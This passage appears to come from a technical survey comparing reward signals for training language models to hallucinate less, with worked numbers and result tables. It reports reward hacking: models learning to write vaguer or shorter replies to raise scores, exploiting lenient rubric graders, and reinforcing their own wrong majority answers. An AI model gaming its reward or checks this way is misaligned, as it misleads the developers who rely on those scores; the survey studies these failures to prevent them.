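The training set consists of factual requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Each request comes with up to ten pages from a web search done before training, and requests with fewer than three pages were dropped. During training, a keyword search selects the eight passages most relevant to each reply, and Qwen3-32B looks for contradictions between the reply and those passages. It checks the whole reply at once, which was two to four times as fast as checking each claim separately. GRPO then updates the model.

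"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a right answer. By the threshold formula given earlier, answering can never earn more than abstaining, however confident the model is. The model keeps answering because training also penalizes drift from the starting model. In theory, the best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

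where π_ref is the starting model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Right answers and abstentions get the same boost, so the ratio between them stays the same, while wrong answers almost disappear if β is small. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, wrongly 78% of the time, and abstains 2% of the time. Under the best policy, it would answer correctly 91% of the time and abstain 9% of the time. On a question it never answers correctly, it would almost always abstain.

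Real training falls well short of this, because a model can't always tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Some of the shares are calculated from the published ones.

| Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
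| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% | 22.3% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 40.2% |
| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 49.4% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 60.9% |

Wrong answers fell by 44.4 percentage points on PopQA and 21.7 on GPQA. When the prompt required an answer to every question, the trained model was right about as often as before, so training had not erased the facts. In biographies, the share of false claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of true ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

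Chen and colleagues argue that graded scores are easier to exploit than a binary reward because they give partial credit. Suppose a reply makes nine true claims and one false one. A score equal to the share of true claims rises from 0.90 to 0.95 if the model adds ten obvious or irrelevant truths. The binary reward stays at 0 until the model removes the false claim.

They compared their reward with VeriScore, a graded score based on supported claims. Both started from Qwen3-8B.

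| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary document reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the quality of replies to general requests. The large drop with VeriScore fits the researchers' observation that the model had learned to write vaguer text. Converting VeriScore to a two-level reward still lowered quality, as did having the whole-reply verifier rate replies from 0 to 10. The advantage therefore seems to come from combining a two-level reward with judging the reply as a whole.

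But a model can increase its binary reward by making fewer claims. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true, a reply with 10 claims has a 35% chance of containing no errors, while one with 30 has a 4% chance. With a weak drift penalty, one of Chen and colleagues' models gave very short, uninformative replies. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

Wen and colleagues found that more detailed rewards worked better. An average of 68.6% of Llama's claims were true across three tests when each claim had its own reward, compared with 64.7% when each reply had a single reward. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' result, because Wen and colleagues' single reward was still a graded total. RLFH also rewarded informative claims, which may have discouraged the vague text that VeriScore encouraged.

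Document checks differ in how they treat claims that the passages don't mention. A verifier that checks only for contradictions accepts such claims, so an invented detail about an obscure person can pass. One that requires support rejects them even when they are true. Both problems are likely to be worst for rare facts, which models also get wrong most often. Comparing a reply with a recorded answer avoids both problems, but each recorded answer covers only one question.

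### Human preferences and rubrics

To build a learned preference model, developers have people compare pairs of replies, then train a model to predict their choices. If it gives replies A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A reward model trained on human comparisons scores replies so that a reply scoring one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons between them. This method works for almost any request, but a person comparing two replies may not check every fact. The model being trained can also exploit errors in the reward model's predictions.

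The limited evidence on hallucination is not encouraging. In Tian and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-Chat made about as many false claims as the version trained only with SFT (see the table above). It made many more true claims in biographies but fewer in medical answers. The two versions differed in more than preference training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

Chen and colleagues tested a similar reward, in which a language model rated each reply's overall quality from 0 to 10. Training on these ratings increased the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. When the researchers corrected a factual error in one reply, its rating rose by only 0.1.

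A rubric replaces the overall rating with specific criteria. For a question about chest pain, the criteria might include listing warning signs and saying when to call an ambulance. A language model checks which criteria the reply meets, and the reward is usually the weighted total of those criteria.

According to Gupta and Joshi, graders that score rubrics mostly err by giving credit too easily. In one study, a weak grader had false-positive rates of 10.3% on medical criteria and 19.8% on science criteria, and false-negative rates of 6.8% and 4.4%. During medical training with this grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the replies did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. This suggests the model was learning to exploit the grader.

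A strong grader prevented that growth, but the trained model's replies were still worse overall because a rubric can leave out important qualities. In another study, rubrics written without reference answers led to a score of 32.0 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written with them.

These results are rubric scores and overall judgments, so they don't show whether hallucination fell. A false statement doesn't lower the rubric score if no criterion covers it. Developers who use rubrics for factual topics therefore need a separate check on the claims.

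### The model's own votes and confidence

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions without using recorded answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and its most common answer serves as the reference. Replies that match it get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%.

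At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct because the model's wrong answers were scattered. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and appears in 10 of 64 replies, while 2 replies are right. The reward is wrong for those 12 replies but correct for the other 52 (81%).

Zuo and colleagues see this as a reason why their method works even when many majority answers are wrong. But a high share of correct rewards can be misleading. In the example, the majority answer acts like a wrong reference answer. J is −0.16, so the update reinforces a falsehood. The improvement probably came from questions with correct majority answers and from learning that carried over between questions. Learning carried over in this way when He and colleagues rewarded confidence. Training on single problems for which the highest-reward reply was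 usually wrong still led a model to solve two other problems.

A model's wrong answers may agree more often on factual questions than on difficult mathematics, because the model can repeat the same misconception. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, "New York" gets three votes and "Paris" gets two, so majority voting would reward the wrong answer. Zuo and colleagues' results on GPQA, a multiple-choice test, also suggest caution. Across six models, accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points, much less than on most of the mathematics tests. Multiple-choice questions have few possible wrong answers, so errors are more likely to coincide.

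*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of wrong votes. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a different answer may happen to win the vote in a small sample. Sampling more replies fixes only the second problem.

In longer training, these rewards tend to fail. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training with majority voting at first matched or beat training with true answers, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps.

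This happens because each update makes the most common answer more common. If each round of training doubled its odds, an answer that appeared in 40% of replies would appear in 96% after five rounds, whether or not it was true. Using a confidence reward, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of its existing answer, right or wrong.

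Average accuracy can hide this damage. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi note that majority voting is reliable only while the right answer holds the majority. Across the three models they studied, 21.6% of problems were lost and only 0.7% newly learned, even though average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

Rewarding confidence directly causes other problems. When He and colleagues rewarded the total probability of a reply, the model wrote very short replies, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewards for low uncertainty per token led to repetition. The confidence-reporting rewards described earlier instead compare the model's stated confidence with whether its answer is right.

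Confidence can still help if the model has little chance to reinforce its own errors. Tian and colleagues' confidence-based version took its probabilities from a fixed model and trained on a fixed set of pairs. It reduced false claims per biography from 6.5 to 3.5, but also reduced true claims from 13.5 to 11.7. Checking claims against Wikipedia instead led to fewer false claims and more true ones than using confidence.

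### The probability of the reference answer

Another approach keeps the answer key but removes the verifier. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. The model writes its reasoning, and the training program then inserts the reference answer and measures how probable the model considers it. For question x, reasoning z and reference answer y*, the reward is

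$$R = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Suppose after some reasoning, the model would answer "Paris" 30% of the time, "Paris, France" 20% of the time and "New York" 50% of the time. If the reference answer is "Paris", VeriFree's reward is 0.30, the probability of that exact answer. Exact matching would give the same reward on average, but with more random variation because each sampled answer scores either 0 or 1. A verifier that accepted both correct forms would give an average of 0.50. VeriFree avoids the false positives of model graders but has the same false negatives as exact matching.

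On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, VeriFree raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's accuracy from 33.3% to 46.9%. Training with a model verifier gave 47.0%.

VeriFree also trains the model to produce the reference answer, with a weight equal to the answer's current probability. A birthday to which the model assigns a probability of 1/365 gets a weight of about 0.003, compared with 1 in ordinary SFT. This should reduce the pressure to memorize unfamiliar facts, and memorizing them can increase hallucination. But VeriFree doesn't reward "I don't know". Any probability the model assigns to abstaining is unavailable for the reference answer, so VeriFree favors guessing, as a binary reward does.

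*RLPR* (2025) bases its reward on the average probability of the reference answer's tokens instead of the probability of the whole answer. If a date has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, the whole answer has a probability of 0.04, but the average is 0.62. Averaging keeps one unlikely token from bringing the reward close to zero. For factual questions, however, that token may be the detail the model gets wrong.

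Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, RLPR's reward ranked a right reply above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule and 69% for a model verifier. The reward still gave too little credit to correct paraphrases. *DARL* (2026) notes that these methods also assume a capable model can evaluate its own outputs consistently. That assumption is weakest for facts the model doesn't know.

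### Choosing and combining checks

The best choice depends mainly on what evidence is available for each question.

- For a short factual question with a recorded answer, use the loop with a separate reward for abstaining. Its verdicts are the easiest to audit.
- For biographies and explanations, check the whole reply against documents. Track the number of true claims as well as the share that are false, to catch a model that is simply saying less.
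- For programs, use unit tests that the model can't edit. For mathematics, use a recorded answer or a formal proof. In both cases, add some impossible problems and reward the model for recognizing them.
- For advice, use a rubric written with reference answers, and check factual claims against documents.
- If there are neither recorded answers nor good documents, use majority voting only for short training runs on small sets. Collecting some reference answers is safer.

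A developer can combine these methods by sending each question to the check that suits it. Even a little outside evidence can make majority voting much more reliable. Gupta and Joshi describe a training method that used Lean to check the majority answer. One model trained this way averaged 35.40, compared with 35.56 when trained with true answers. In another study, labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

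The outside check can help even when it is quite inaccurate, as long as it only adjusts the votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a tool can correct a popular wrong answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25–39% of the answers its verifier accepted were right. Giving those answers more weight still beat majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding every answer the verifier rejected made results worse.

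Adding a quality score to a factual reward changes how sure a model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining. Suppose a document check gives 1 to a true answer or an abstention and 0 to a false answer, and the quality score adds up to 1. A detailed answer might get 0.9 for quality and "I don't know" only 0.1. The totals would be 1.9 for a true answer, 0.9 for a false one and 1.1 for an abstention, so answering would get more reward on average whenever the model is more than 20% sure.

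Multiplying the two scores instead would lower the threshold to about 11%. The quality score can therefore bring back the incentive to guess, even if every factual verdict is correct. If the scores are added, the developer could set a 50% threshold by giving every abstention a fixed total of 1.4, halfway between the totals for true and false answers.
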